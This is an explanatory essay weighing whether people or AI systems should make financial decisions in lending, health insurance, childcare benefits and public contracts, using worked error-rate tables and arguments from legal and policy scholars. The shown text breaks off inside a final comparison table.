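# Should AI Be Kept from Making Financial Decisions in Money, Healthcare, Childcare and Government?

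## What is being decided and what a limit would mean

Banks, insurers and government agencies use software to help decide who receives money and on what terms. Lenders have scored loan applicants by computer for decades. Health insurers use algorithms to review requests for treatment, and benefit offices use models to flag claims that look fraudulent. Firms have recently begun to deploy AI agents, which plan and carry out steps by themselves, such as comparing offers and paying for one. A current dispute in AI governance is whether the law should let such systems make these decisions or reserve them for people. The dispute centres on money (lending, trading and payments), healthcare, childcare and government.

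People group these four areas because in each, somebody decides who gets money or care, and the person waiting for the answer often has nowhere else to go. A parent cannot apply to a different state for childcare benefit, and a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for an operation can rarely change insurer before needing it. European lawmakers gave a similar reason in *Recital 58* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. They wrote that people who apply for public benefits and services typically depend on them and are "in a vulnerable position in relation to the responsible authorities". The Act puts benefits, public healthcare and credit scoring under a single heading on access to essential services. *Essential Services Spotlight*, a guide by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, goes through the items under that heading.

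The grouping is imperfect. A borrower can try another bank, though that helps little if the next bank relies on the same credit score. A company that loses a public contract can sell to other customers, and the Act's heading on essential services does not cover contracts. With contracts, the people who lack an alternative are taxpayers and those who have to use a road or school built under the contract.

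A financial decision is one that grants, refuses, prices, moves or reclaims money. A bank that offers a borrower £10,000 at 9% interest has granted a loan and priced it. A health insurer makes a financial decision when it pays or refuses a hospital bill, and often earlier, through prior authorization, the approval that a doctor or hospital must obtain before the insurer will pay for a treatment. In childcare, an agency makes one when it pays a parent a benefit towards nursery fees, cuts it, or claims it back years later, as the Dutch tax authority wrongly did to thousands of families in the childcare benefits affair. In government, a ministry decides where public money goes when it picks a bidder to build a bridge. An adverse decision is one that goes against the borrower, patient or parent (the affected person), such as a refusal, a cut, a debt or a charge. The bank, insurer or agency that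 runs the software is its operator.

Much of the software in a benefits office makes no decisions of this kind. On its AI Act service desk, the European Commission excludes two kinds of program from the category of systems that evaluate eligibility. One matches people with support services and fills in part of their application, and the other only chooses which office or official should assess a claim. But the choice of official may affect the result, for example if one refuses claims twice as often as another.

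### What the software is, and what it may do

The simplest systems apply fixed rules. A programmer writes down conditions that a manager or legislator chose, for instance that no benefit is paid above a certain household income. The same file always gets the same answer, and anyone with the rulebook can trace a refusal to the rule that produced it, though that rule may still be a bad one.

Developers build statistical models from past cases, such as thousands of old loans. A learning procedure finds the combination of features that best separates borrowers who repaid from those who did not. The finished model gives each new applicant a score, and people at the lender choose the cut-off below which it refuses a loan. Moving the cut-off can change who gets a loan without any change to the model. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit research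 centre FinRegLab, describes such models as generally static. They produce a score or a yes/no answer, and the same inputs give the same output until developers update the model with newer data.

An AI agent works towards a goal by splitting it into steps, using tools such as a database, a web browser or a payment account, reading the results and choosing the next step. Developers build most of today's agents around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can write, summarise and reason in words. Language models draw their output from a range of probable answers, so the same request can lead to somewhat different results each time. Agents are also harder to test. Quick and colleagues caution that checking each component separately may not show how the components will behave together. They also warn that some products sold as "agents" only give advice and cannot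 act on it.

How much power a system has depends less on its type than on its role. Software can advise, make decisions or carry them out. *From automation to autonomy* (Zhang and Garvey, 2025) gives a banking example of all three. An agent detects that a customer owes money on a credit card while holding surplus funds in a savings account. It can advise the customer by suggesting a payment plan. It can decide to make a transfer, if the customer has agreed in advance to let it do so up to some threshold. And it can move the money. A sophisticated agent might only advise, while much simpler trading bots have for years bought and sold without asking anyone, within boundaries that a person set.

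Decision support is a score, flag or recommendation that a person is meant to weigh before deciding. An automated decision takes effect without a person having judged the case. In practice the two overlap. An official who clicks "accept" on two hundred recommendations an hour is formally making the decisions but has little time to judge each case. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias.

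*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, arranges these possibilities by what is left for the human to do. The person may use AI as a tool, plan and act together with it, or hear its recommendation and then decide. With more autonomous systems, the person becomes an "approver", who authorises actions the AI has prepared, and finally an "observer", who watches outcomes while the AI acts continuously within agreed limits. The step from approver to observer matters most for writing a limit, because it replaces human review, in which a person judges each case before anything happens to the customer, with human monitoring, in which a person can stop the system but does not judge each case. Mills expects few parts of financial services to become entirely autonomous, but thinks accountability gets harder to trace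 as a system becomes more autonomous.

### Forms a limit can take

"Keep AI out of financial decisions" could mean several different rules, and people who support the idea may disagree about which one they want.

- A ban. The software may not do the thing at all. Bans can be narrow: when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it trained the system to refuse bank transfers but let it make purchases if the user approved them, according to Quick and colleagues. A ban on deciding can also leave advice untouched.
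- Human review of every case. The software may score and recommend, but a person must judge each file before the decision takes effect. The cost grows with the number of files, which removes much of the saving that led the operator to buy the software.
- Human review of adverse decisions only. The machine may say yes by itself; a no has to come from a person. This puts the effort where the affected person stands to lose. It assumes that a yes is harmless, and sometimes it isn't: a borrower may get a loan that he cannot repay, or a parent an overpayment that the agency later reclaims.
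- A cap on amounts. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, proposed human approval for transactions above certain thresholds in draft guidance that TechCentral (2026) reported. Caps are easy to write into software. But €200 is nothing to a bank and may be a week's food to a family, and an agent can make many small payments unless the cap also covers their total.
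- Human monitoring with a power to stop. Someone watches the refusal rate or the flow of payments and shuts the system down if it goes wrong. This suits decisions that come too fast for anyone to judge singly. One mistaken refusal among thousands will not show up on such a person's screen.

An operator can combine these. The sensible combination depends partly on how often the software is wrong about the people it flags, and that rate is easy to misjudge.

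### Why most flags can be wrong

A false positive is an innocent or eligible case that a system wrongly flags. The share of flags that are false depends on the system's error rates and on the base rate, which is how common the thing it looks for is. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 families receive a childcare benefit and 1% of them commit fraud. An agency runs a model that catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest families.

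| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent families | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest families | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,750 families that the model flags, 4,950 are honest, or 86%. Even so, the model classifies 94,850 of the 100,000 families correctly, so a supplier could truthfully advertise it as about 95% accurate. A program that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate but would catch no fraud. Most of the flags are wrong because honest families outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among the honest produces more flags than a high success rate among the fraudulent.

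If a share *p* of families commit fraud, and the model flags a share *s* of them and a share *f* of honest families, the chance that a flagged family is guilty is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With the figures above, this is 0.008 / 0.0575, or about 14%. If fraud were ten times as common, the same model would flag 8,000 guilty families and 4,500 innocent ones, so only 36% of its flags would be false. If fraud stayed at 1%, the agency could cut false flags to half of all flags only with a model that wrongly flags about 0.8% of honest families instead of 5% and still catches as much fraud.

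The flag is still useful. A flagged family is about fourteen times as likely to be guilty as a family picked at random, which is a good reason to open its file first. The effect on innocent families depends on what happens after the flag. If officials spend an hour reading each flagged file, the work takes three or four people a year, and most of the innocent families may never notice. If the flag itself stops the payment, 4,950 honest families lose their childcare money.

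An inspector who made the same errors at the same rates as the model would wrongly accuse the same proportion of innocent families. But the model screens all 100,000 families overnight, while a small team of inspectors would never have opened most of the files.

### How far finance firms have gone

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), found that 52% of 352 finance firms were adopting agentic AI, its term for systems built from AI agents. This includes 29% that were only piloting it and 23% that had gone further. Adoption was higher among young technology-based firms (57%) than traditional institutions (45%). Including pilots, 57% of all the firms reported using some form of AI in fraud detection and 54% in credit risk modelling. The firms volunteered for the survey, which ran from October 2025 to January 2026, and reported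 on themselves. The researchers caution that firms already keen on AI may have been more likely to reply.

On 26 October 2026, the Bank of England and the FCA published a later British survey that covers what the agents do. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that, of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% had deployed agents and the same share used them for decision support. In addition, 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that these results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

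So the large headline numbers are mostly about software that advises, or that helps staff write code. The 46% is harder to interpret than the 2%, because an agent that acts within predefined rules may do so without a person judging the case. Whether that counts as an automated financial decision depends on whether the agent is filing a document or charging a customer. The FCA found that 16% of UK consumers use AI to support their personal finances, mainly to summarise, explain and compare, although Mills reports that one adult in five is open to letting AI make the decisions.

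Private health insurers in the United States widely use algorithms to review, approve and deny coverage, according to Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security, December 2025). Schneier and Sanders would judge each use of AI in its own context, but they want AI to spread power rather than concentrate it in a central authority.

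The view that people should keep financial decisions in all four domains rests mainly on that worry about power and on how severe the harm is when a decision is wrong. Defenders of automation reply that people decide worse, cost more and are harder to hold to account than a system that records every decision. Others would set the limit by the risk of each decision rather than by domain, so that a machine might approve a small loan but could not, by itself, reclaim five years of childcare benefit.

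## The case for keeping these decisions with people

Writers who want people to keep these decisions mostly deal with one domain each, or with one kind of software. Their reasons fit together into a single argument:

1. A wrong decision about money or care can do severe harm, such as debt, eviction or an untreated illness, and a later correction often fails to undo it.
2. A fault in software repeats the same mistake in every similar case at once.
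3. The operator can gain from mistakes in one direction, so it has little reason to look for them.
4. The affected person usually cannot go elsewhere and is badly placed to appeal.
5. We can ask a person why she decided as she did, and hold her to the answer.
6. So people should make the financial decisions in money, healthcare, childcare and government.

Most businesses correct their mistakes because mistakes cost them money or because customers complain and leave. If neither pressure works well for these decisions, someone has to check the case before the harm happens.

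### Harm that a refund does not repair

Suppose a benefits office stops a family's payments by mistake and restores them eight months later with full back pay. If the family has lost its flat in the meantime, the money won't bring it back. Similarly, if an insurer reverses a refusal after six months, the patient's illness may no longer respond to the treatment.

American agencies were already leaving decisions this important to software almost twenty years ago. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron described systems that ended people's food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. Other systems identified parents who seemed to owe child support and prompted agencies to start collecting it, and others marked small firms as ineligible for federal contracts.

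Many financial decisions have much less serious consequences. A shopper who is refused a £300 store card can usually pay some other way, and a bank that blocks a genuine payment can release it within the hour. Money, healthcare, childcare and government all involve both serious and minor decisions.

The move to software can also be hard for the agency to reverse. Florida cut the workforce of its Department of Children and Family Services by 43% after automating public benefits, according to Citron. If such a system turns out to be bad, the people who knew how to judge a case may have left. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum warned that a computer can become so enmeshed in an organisation that nobody can remove it "without fatally impairing the whole structure" (quoted in Rough Type's *Eliza’s world*).

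### One fault, two thousand families

To illustrate the claim about repetition, suppose 100,000 eligible families apply for a childcare benefit. A thousand clerks judge a hundred applications each, and each clerk wrongly refuses two. The agency then replaces the clerks with a model that also wrongly refuses 2% of the families. But all the model's mistakes come from misreading the income of parents whose earnings change from month to month. There are 4,000 such families, so the model wrongly refuses half of them.

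| Wrong refusals | Clerks | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Among 4,000 families with irregular earnings | 80 | 2,000 |
| Among the other 96,000 families | 1,920 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Still refused after applying a second time | 40 | 2,000 |

The model has the same overall error rate as the clerks, but it gives a family with irregular earnings a 50% chance of a wrong refusal instead of 2%. The last row matters more. A family wrongly refused by a clerk can apply again next month and meet a different clerk, who has a 98% chance of getting it right. The model will read the same payslips the same way every month until somebody finds the fault. Most families can borrow to get through one missed payment, but far fewer can manage a year of them.

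The example makes the clerks look better than they are, because it assumes that they err independently. Real clerks share a handbook, a training course and some prejudices, so if the handbook misstates the rule on irregular earnings, a thousand clerks will misapply it together. Errors concentrated in one group are also easier to find and fix than scattered ones, which look like bad luck. Two thousand complaints from shift workers form a pattern, and one correction fixes every case. So repetition makes software worse than clerks only when nobody checks who is losing, or when nobody with the power to fix the fault wants to.

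Citron found that programmers routinely changed the substance of rules when they translated them into code, creating policy that no legislature had debated. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes this more often to mistake or inattention than to intent. A model can also predict the wrong thing. Optum's ImpactPro, which helps choose patients for extra care, predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) points out that costs are a poor guide to need where access to care is unequal. A sick patient who rarely manages to see a doctor has low costs, so the model will tend to rank her as healthier than she is.

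### Why a fault may last

An insurer saves money when it wrongly refuses a claim and loses money when it wrongly pays one, so it will probably notice overpayments sooner. How much operators actually profit from errors in their favor is an empirical question, but the argument depends only on their being tempted to.

Software also makes deliberate abuse easier. A manager who wants a thousand clerks to refuse more applications has to tell them, and some of them may object or talk to a journalist. One employee can get the same result by changing a model's cut-off. The protection that clerks offer is real but limited, since they have carried out plenty of harsh instructions without complaint. Wang and colleagues add that agencies buying a system often don't notice they are handing policy decisions to the seller.

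The affected person could in theory supply the missing pressure by appealing, but Citron gives two reasons why this may fail. First, hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. Second, American courts may not provide the expert who could show them otherwise, because they decide how much procedure someone is due by weighing the cost of an extra safeguard against its value, the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Suppose an expert charges $50,000 to work out how the software reached its result, and the family stands to lose $3,000. The expert is not worth the money. If the same fault hit 2,000 families, $6 million would be at stake and the expert would be worth hiring, but each hearing concerns only one family.

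Wang and colleagues make a similar point about the operator's costs. A worthwhile appeal requires the operator to explain the data and the model to the person and to pay staff to reconsider the case, which reduces the savings that justified the software. None of the eight systems they examined seemed to offer a satisfactory way to contest a decision.

Another reason to keep these decisions with people is that they can be asked to explain them. The benefit systems that Citron studied in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, so a reviewer could not work out why a claim had been refused. A clerk could have explained a mistake, such as misreading a payslip. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation*, describe cases where neither the staff nor the software carries full responsibility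 for a result. They warn that adding an overseer without training or authority could be worse than having none, because it makes the system look legitimate.

But missing records are a design flaw that builders can fix. Citron proposed better notice to the people concerned, protections at hearings, and quality control by investigators who test the system as a whole, not a return to clerks. Such investigations would address the problem of the $50,000 expert, because one investigation serves all the families.

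### Objecting to errors, and objecting anyway

Some of these writers object to software because it makes too many mistakes, while others would object even if it made hardly any. Both groups recommend similar limits today, but different evidence would count against each position.

Wang and colleagues belong mainly to the first camp. They examine what they call predictive optimization, software that uses machine learning to predict something about a person's future and bases a decision on the prediction. Two of their eight cases are plainly financial, Upstart's model for loans and SCOR's Velogica for life insurance. They checked each case against seven flaws. One is that a decision can change the predicted outcome, as when a lender charges a risky borrower more and the higher payments push him into default. Another is that a lender learns only from people who received loans and never discovers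 which of the others would have repaid. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that the developer must show how its product avoids the flaws.

Shifting the burden of proof in this way seems reasonable where the stakes are high, but the evidence on finance is thinner than the general thesis suggests. For Upstart, the paper has concrete evidence of one flaw, the limited accuracy of such predictions, and partial or circumstantial evidence of the other six. For Velogica, the evidence of all seven is partial. A human loan officer also sets rates that cause defaults and never sees how rejected applicants would have done. Wang and colleagues describe human judgment as noisy, costly and biased, and their alternatives include simple published rules, lotteries among qualified applicants and increasing the supply of whatever is scarce. Their criticisms of the model don't justify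 returning the decision to a loan officer.

People who object to software making these decisions because it makes errors should change their minds if it does better than people on the same cases. The comparison would have to cover how many errors each makes, who bears them and how long they last. Some writers accept this, including the technology blogger officialmscott, who in *Do Less, Government* calls for statutes that stop government software from deciding benefits, child welfare cases and tax enforcement, but only until there are auditable guarantees of correctness, fairness and appeal.

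In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), a reply to a hostile review by a founder of AI research, Weizenbaum repeated that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer might attain. But he objected that a computer's experience of the world must differ from a human being's, so its intelligence would stay alien to some human affairs. According to Just Tech's summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding, which a programmer can reduce to calculation, from choosing, which takes judgment and can include emotion. He also thought we dehumanise people whenever we treat them as less than whole persons.

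Weizenbaum's main example was psychotherapy, but his argument also applies to decisions about benefits. A mother who missed a deadline because her son was in hospital may want someone to understand what that week was like. Even if software classified her excuse correctly and paid her, on Weizenbaum's view the agency would still have treated her as a file. Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data as a Human Right*, also argue from human dignity. They want red lines around high-stakes automation that a person's consent cannot override, because people agree to online terms they can neither evaluate nor negotiate. Akhil Bhardwaj, in *Governments are rushing to embrace AI. They should think twice*, starts with errors, then asks whether we should cede control even to systems as accurate as their makers promise, though he mostly leaves that question open.

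Better accuracy from a model cannot refute this position, so holding it can mean accepting more wrong decisions. If a model wrongly refused 2 families in 1,000 and officials wrongly refused 20, insisting on officials would wrongly deny a benefit to 18 more families. Its defenders could let each family choose, though Alvarez-Pallete and colleagues would not allow that in high-stakes cases. It would help to know what people choose when both options are really open to them, and whether they feel better treated by an official who spends twenty seconds on their file. Weizenbaum himself complained of surgeons who come to see patients as objects to cut and sew, so he knew that having a human decide does not guarantee humane treatment. On these grounds, a right to explain oneself to somebody who can change the result seems defensible to me, but not a right to have a human issue the decision.

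The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 include a milder principle, that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene, interviewed in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), took this to mean that we don't mind machines deciding as long as we chose to let them. A parliament that votes to automate a benefit would meet that condition.

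Neither keeping these decisions with people nor giving them to AI helps when the rule itself is bad. If a law requires a family to repay a whole year's childcare money over one missing receipt, it can ruin them whether a clerk or a program applies it. Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) recalls Weizenbaum's minimal rule for computer scientists: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do".

### Whole domains, or only refusals?

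The premises of the numbered argument above do not support its conclusion about all financial decisions in the four domains. The severe harms come mostly from refusals, cuts and debts. Few people need protection from an automated system that pays their nursery fees on time, and most people who want a decision explained have lost something because of it.

Wang and colleagues argue that the justification a decision needs depends on how severe its consequences are, how much choice the person has, whether a government is deciding, and whether the decision hands out an opportunity or a burden. All but the third can vary within a single agency. For example, an office that pays a childcare benefit may later demand five years of it back.

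A rule covering only adverse decisions would miss some harmful cases. The premise about the operator's gain applies to whichever decisions make money, and for a lender that profits from fees and high interest, those can be approvals. In public contracts, the abuse to fear is an award to a favoured bidder. Some decisions are also hard to classify as adverse or favourable. A borrower who asked for 9% and gets 19% has received a loan, but on worse terms, and an agency can leave a claim "pending" for months without ever refusing it.

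The best defence of limiting AI across a whole domain is practical, because a flat rule is harder to erode step by step. Officialmscott describes how an agency first lets software draft letters, then lets it score cases, and finally lets it refuse the low scorers by changing one setting. But officialmscott would still let software give a human reviewer labelled, non-binding summaries, and would exempt private markets because a bank's customers can switch, so the limit would not cover money, one of the four domains in this report.

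Trooper Sanders, who ran a nonprofit that helps people claim benefits when he wrote *Humans Must Control Human-Serving AI* (2023), would let software do rote work in welfare offices but not replace staff in deciding eligibility or resolving disputes. He notes that before Australia's Robodebt scheme, compliance officers checked flagged payments by hand and contacted the recipients. In *The Scored Society* (2014), Citron and Pasquale want regulators to test scoring systems and people to have a meaningful chance to challenge adverse decisions.

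Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, draw the line by how much control the user gives up. They sort AI agents into five levels, weigh benefits and risks under headings such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and conclude that risk to people rises with autonomy. They reason from products and literature and do not count how often agents at each level did harm. They would rule out only the top level, agents that write and run their own code beyond the limits their developers set. In their financial example, an agent given access to a bank account for shopping could drain it. An agent that only chooses among the tools its developers gave it could do the same, so a ban on full autonomy would not protect the account.

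Together, the premises are strongest when a person faces a refusal, a cut or a debt and cannot switch to another provider, as is often true of government benefits and sometimes of health insurance. In those cases, there is a good argument for human review before the decision takes effect. The argument is weaker for ordinary lending, and there is almost none against software that approves an affordable loan in ten seconds.

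## The case for automating them

The argument for human review depends on people deciding cases reasonably well, and defenders of automation want to check whether they do. The loan officers, claims assessors and benefit officials who decide now are often inconsistent and slow, they have biases, and some take bribes. If software makes fewer mistakes than they do, requiring a person to decide means accepting more wrong refusals.

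Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues in *The Law of AI for Good* that critics apply a double standard by treating one failure by a system as proof that the technology isn't ready, while rarely asking how often people fail at the same task. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) proposes comparing people and machines on six points: how well each performs now, how many people each can serve, how well outsiders can understand its decisions, how easily they can trace a failure, how much it will probably improve, and who is liable. Where the machine does better, she would give people a right to demand it and would sometimes forbid human intervention.

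Her precedent is aviation, where aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. The comparison with money is loose, though, because an altimeter shows within seconds whether the autopilot is holding altitude, while a lender waits years to find out whether a loan was good.

### Different officials, different answers

Suppose one benefits official refuses 10% of claims, a colleague refuses 30%, and the office hands out files at random. At least 20 of every 100 claimants would get a different answer from the other official, even though the office's average refusal rate looks normal. The law professor Cass Sunstein calls this unwanted variation noise, and he argues in *Governing by Algorithm* (2022) that algorithms eliminate it, which prevents unequal treatment and reduces errors. The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms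 in Governance* (2023) reports that he compares it to a lottery, because the outcome depends partly on which judge gets the case.

Inconsistency between clerks also means that a family refused by one can apply again and be approved by another, but this helps only families who think it worth trying, not those who accept the first refusal letter.

Sunstein's claim holds for fixed rules and static models. AI agents built on language models can give different answers to the same request, so they bring some of the noise back. In *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society* (2023), the economist Stuart Mills accepts most of Sunstein's theory but argues that its users also need to consider empirical and technical problems.

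People also err in consistent directions. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Sunstein, 2023) says that judges deciding bail show "Current Offense Bias" and "Mugshot Bias" compared with algorithms. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2019) reports a study of bail in New York. Its algorithm separated high-risk from low-risk defendants so much better than judges did that they could in principle have jailed 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. That figure is an estimate of what would have happened, and it comes from court decisions about liberty, not money.

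Albania's government named an AI system its minister for public contracts. The reason it gave was roughly that nobody can bribe a scoring rule, though a bidder can still bribe whoever writes the rule or enters the data.

### What Meehl and Grove measured

The evidence against expert judgment is much older than modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on whether clinicians or statistical formulas better predict how people will turn out. A clinician judges from someone's history, test results and interview notes, sometimes after talking to colleagues, while a formula combines the same kinds of facts by a fixed equation. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 studies and found that the formula almost always did as well as the clinician or better. In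 a 1996 preface that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that the later studies had overwhelmingly come out like the few he had in 1954.

The comparison was fair to the experts. Bishop and Trout explain that both sides predicted the same individual cases, and that the expert always had at least as much information as the formula, often more. According to the University of Minnesota's *Personality Measurement Clinstix*, a set of lecture slides, 63 studies favoured the formula, 65 found similar performance and 8 favoured the expert. Training and experience made no measurable difference. Formulas had a larger advantage in studies that included interviews, which counts against the expectation that a face-to-face meeting improves the decision.

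*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis published in 2000 by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were only about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and about half the studies were ties. But a formula that only matches experts can still be worth using because it costs less.

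These studies measured predictions about human health and behaviour. Predicting whether a borrower will repay is a similar task. Whether a family's income fell below the limit in March is a question of fact, and the hard part is usually getting the right payslip, but the formulas in these studies combined facts that somebody had already gathered. The overall counts also don't show who suffered from the remaining errors or whether anyone could get them corrected. Experiments that compare models with loan officers are closer to the decisions at issue here.

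### Decisions that come late or never

A family can lose its flat while waiting eight months for a correct first decision, just as it can while waiting for an office to correct a mistake. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, points out in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* that some American claimants already wait years for an agency's ruling.

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. Software would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would then review each recommendation and sign or revise it. This would cut the time one referee needs for 1,000 rulings from nearly two years to about 83 hours, or two working weeks. Five minutes is the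 plan's target, not a measured result, and it leaves very little time to check a recommendation against a transcript.

Some decisions are never made because the case is too small to cover a clerk's wages. A lender would earn £12 in interest on a £200 loan for three months at 24% a year. If an employee paid £20 an hour spends 45 minutes on the application, the lender loses £3 even if the borrower repays in full. It will probably stop offering such loans, and statistics on wrong refusals won't include the people who would have repaid. Software that assesses an application for a few pence makes the loan possible. *Old Laws for New Machines* (Bossone, 2026), an article for the International Monetary Fund, reports that models in Kenya score people on their mobile payments, which has widened credit for small entrepreneurs and people without bank accounts. More lending isn't necessarily good for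 borrowers, and Bossone warns that such models may miss people who leave little data.

Lobel uses the term "ignoring scarcity" for overlooking cases where people may have no human alternative to automation. In her medical example, researchers compare a program that reads X-rays with two highly trained radiologists working together, though most patients will never have two radiologists. Likewise, the realistic alternative to an automated small loan may be no loan. Her financial example is less useful here because JPMorgan Chase's COIN program interprets commercial loan agreements, work that took legal staff 360,000 hours a year, but does not decide whether to lend.

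A state can also shorten a queue by hiring more referees, if taxpayers will pay for them. Speed doesn't justify letting software refuse people, because an office could automate the easy approvals and leave its staff more time for the other cases.

### Running the same case twice

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a self-employed woman, and she suspects that a man with the same accounts would have got it. If a loan officer made the decision, her lawyer can ask him why, but he may lie or not know the reason himself. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, people often make choices automatically and construct their reasons afterwards. Giving him the same file with a man's name on it wouldn't be a fair test either, because he would remember the original.

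If a model refuses a woman's application, auditors can test fairly directly whether her sex affected the decision. They change the sex recorded in her file, leave the rest alone and run the model again. If the refusal becomes an approval, they have evidence that her sex made the difference. They can then repeat the test on every application from the past year and count the women affected.

Auditors then look for the source of the gap. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screener, the program that scores applicants, from the trainer, the procedure that built the screener from past data. Auditors can examine which data the trainer used, which features it could draw on and what outcome its designers told it to predict. Part of a gap may reflect real differences in applicants' finances, and these records help auditors separate that part from the rest. The bank can then correct the rule in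 every branch on the same day and rerun refused applications to find the people it should have accepted. Retraining a thousand loan officers takes longer, and some will not change how they decide.

Kleinberg and colleagues overstate the difficulty when they call this kind of experiment impossible with humans, since investigators sometimes send lenders matched pairs of applicants who differ only in race or sex. But each pair tests one officer on one day, while auditors can run a model on a million altered files. They have to choose the alterations carefully, because a model that never uses sex may still penalise a two-year gap in earnings, and changing only the recorded sex won't reveal that. With an AI agent, they would have to run each file many times and compare the refusal rates.

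All this depends on the operator keeping the data and the model and letting someone inspect them. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without a duty to do so, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. The benefit systems that Citron studied kept no record of how they reached a result. A claimant may do better with a clerk whom her lawyer can question than with a system like that. So the argument that software is easier to audit supports automation only where good rules exist and someone enforces them.

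Coglianese and the lawyer David Lehr are more optimistic about automation in government. *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2018) argues that agencies can meet legal and public demands for transparency, partly by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. That might satisfy a court, but a claimant who is refused wants to know what was wrong with her claim. In a summary of their earlier article *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) expect gains in accuracy, fairness and efficiency, but also want agencies to keep ways for officials to engage empathically with the public.

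### Is there a right to a human decision?

According to *The right to human decision*, governments with authority over most of the world's population, including the European Union, China and the United States, have endorsed some right to have a person review important automated decisions. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) tests the possible grounds for such a right and finds none sufficient.

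Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks machine learning will often produce fewer false positives and false negatives than people on tasks that both can do. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes under pressure from residents, and the people who took over found far fewer. Huq also considers the arguments that people want to take part in decisions that affect them and give their reasons, and that a state owes each citizen a reasoned, individual decision. He replies that governments already make many serious decisions, such as stopping someone in the street, without giving reasons.

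Huq's answer on dignity is the most direct reply to Weizenbaum. A welfare claimant who meets an official has to let a powerful stranger, who may dislike her, examine her failings. Huq suspects that many people would find an impersonal decision less humiliating, but the evidence he and Lobel cite leans the other way. In a 2018 survey, most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care, and in experiments patients gave up better care to have a human decide. Lobel considers this irrational. It would be if the patients misjudged the machine's accuracy, but some of them may simply care who decides. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object more generally that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which arguments based on human error leave out.

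Huq also sympathises with the worry about power. Machine learning needs a lot of data and computing, so organisations that are already powerful will mostly be the ones to adopt it. But he doubts that scattered individuals could correct this by each demanding a human decision, and would rather break up the concentrations of power directly. He suggests a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision instead of a human one, meaning a decision that uses sound data and meets industry and constitutional standards.

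Huq himself thinks machines are unsuitable where past data are lacking, where there is no measurable outcome to predict, or where the decision has an ethical component. None of these limits rules out using machines to predict loan defaults. Machines are probably unsuitable for choosing the builder of a large bridge, since few past bridges are similar enough to learn from. Whether a son's illness excuses a mother's missed deadline is partly an ethical question, so by Huq's argument an official would still decide it, even in an office that automated everything else.

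### Who bears the errors, and who chooses the goal

A lower average error rate can hide a worse result for some people. Suppose 100,000 eligible families apply for a benefit and 10,000 of them have irregular earnings. Clerks wrongly refuse 5% of each group. A model wrongly refuses 12% of the families with irregular earnings and 2% of the others, which is 3% overall.

| Wrong refusals | Clerks decide all | Model decides all | Clerks decide irregular earnings, model the rest |
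|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular earnings (10,000) | 500 | 1,200 | 500 |
| Other families (90,000) | 4,500 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Total | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,300 |

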